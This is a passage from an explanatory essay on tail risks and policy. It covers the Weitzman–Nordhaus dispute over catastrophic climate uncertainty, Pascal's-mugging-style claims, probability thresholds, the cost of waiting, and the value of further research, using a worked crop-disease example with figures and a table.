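To estimate *k*, he looked at severe falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and at a second set of economic disasters. Most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With *k* = 3, the theorem would require η to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's usual aversion to risk. This evidence is useful but indirect, because wars and revolutions in single countries may not show how bad a global climate disaster could be.

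Nordhaus also uses Antarctic ice cores to cap climate sensitivity at roughly 12°C. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together in the past, partly because warming itself releases carbon dioxide. A simple comparison of the two therefore exaggerates how much warming the gas causes, so the resulting estimate is a reasonable upper limit.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answers an earlier version of this reply. He accepts that the infinity is easy to remove by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but says the result then depends on exactly where the limit is. A limit on temperature would not solve this either, since nobody knows how much damage 10°C of warming would do.

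They also disagree about how to combine studies. Weitzman averaged the tails of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got about a 5 percent chance of a value above 7°C. Nordhaus objects that combining studies that are at least partly independent should narrow the range, and that averaging their upper limits does not account for this. Weitzman replies that the studies are better seen as rival models, any one of which might be right. In the table at the start of this section, treating the crop studies as independent measurements gives a 0.2 percent chance of a loss above 8 percent, while allowing that either side could be wrong gives 41 percent.

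Nordhaus has the better argument about the theorem, since its infinite result depends on assumptions that few people would accept if they saw their consequences. But Weitzman is right that analysts can't simply leave out the tail. If moving an arbitrary cut-off changes the recommended policy, analysts should say so. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule determines when to rely on cost-benefit analysis.

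### Could any imaginable disaster dictate policy?

If small probabilities of enormous harm can justify action, someone can demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose a man warns the official that the crop disease will spread to every plant on Earth and cause 10 quadrillion dollars in damage unless the government pays him for a secret cure. Even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is right, the expected damage is 10 million dollars, and he can name a larger figure if that isn't enough to justify paying him.

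One response is to ignore every risk whose probability falls below some threshold. Weitzman calls such thresholds arbitrary, and they can also be inconsistent, because a person could divide one serious risk into a thousand smaller ones and ignore them all. The threshold would also have to be very low. Quiggin notes that the annual risk of death in rich countries is about 1 percent, yet nobody thinks drivers or smokers should disregard it.

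A better limit is to require evidence that the extreme could happen and that the proposed action would prevent it. Weitzman uses such evidence to rank disasters. The record of orbits and past impacts shows that a giant asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth in the next two centuries. He is also fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops spreading out of control, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations. He worries more about the climate because carbon dioxide is rising faster than at any time in the 800,000 years recorded in ice cores. These judgments are rough, but people can use facts to argue about them.

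A record of a neighbouring country losing 12 percent of its harvest would be relevant evidence about the crop disease. The man with the secret cure has no comparable evidence. Even a real chance of a 40 percent loss would not justify a reserve too small to help.

The official should also look for extremes on the other side. Ord and colleagues discuss the worry that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The same applies to paying the man, who might use the money to spread the disease. This answer works when there is no evidence either way. It is less reliable when the stakes have no limit, because even a very slight reason to favour one side would then settle the choice, which is another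 reason to doubt that the stakes are unlimited.

Finally, the official should consider the cost of waiting. Suppose the country could import emergency grain for 10 million dollars after seeing the harvest, in time to prevent the shortage. Waiting would cost 10*p* million dollars on average, and buying the reserve now would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 20 percent. An official who put *p* at 2.06 percent should wait, but one who put it at 41 percent should still buy.

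Waiting is less attractive when the damage is hard to reverse. Weitzman estimates that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years, and 20 percent after 1,000 years. By the time people learned that the climate was unusually sensitive, it might be too late to avoid much of the warming. But large investments in clean energy are hard to reverse too, and some may turn out to be unnecessary. Irreversibility therefore doesn't automatically favour early action, but it is a reason to compare the harm from waiting too long with the harm from investing too much.

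### When more research is worth paying for

The official could also pay for another study before deciding. The study would improve the decision only if some possible result would change what the official does.

Suppose a perfect study could reveal in advance whether the loss will exceed 8 percent. The official would then buy the reserve only when it was necessary, at an average cost of 2*p* million dollars. The value of the study is the difference between that and the cost of the best choice without it:

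$$\text{value}=\min(2,\,100p)-2p$$

| Official's belief | *p* | Best choice without the study | Value of a perfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts only the ninth study | 0.002% | Don't buy | About $2,000 |
| The 95-to-5 mixture | 2.06% | Buy | $1.96 million |
| Doubts both sides | 41% | Buy | $1.2 million |
| Doubts only the earlier studies | 82% | Buy | $0.4 million |

The study is most valuable when *p* is close to 2 percent, because the official is then nearly indifferent between the two choices. It is almost worthless to someone who is already sure that the ninth study is wrong. But that person should first consider whether such certainty is justified, since giving another view even 5 percent weight makes the study about 900 times as valuable.

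Real studies are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose the official doubts both sides and can commission the tenth survey from our earlier example, whose possible flaws are unrelated to the ninth's. If it reports a loss of 3 percent, *p* falls from 41 percent to about 1 percent, and the official can skip the reserve. If it reports 9 percent, the official buys the reserve, as they would have anyway. Averaged over all its possible results, the survey is worth only about $250,000. If it costs more than that, the official should buy the reserve without it.

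A larger survey that used the ninth team's formula would be almost useless to the official, because it would leave *p* at around 40 percent and the official would still buy the reserve. Scientists might still learn something from it.

The price of the reserve matters as much as the evidence. If the reserve cost 40 million dollars instead of 2 million, it would be worth buying only when *p* was above 40 percent. Even with the same disease and the same nine studies, the official who doubts both sides would then find buying and not buying almost equally good, and a perfect study would be worth about 24 million dollars.
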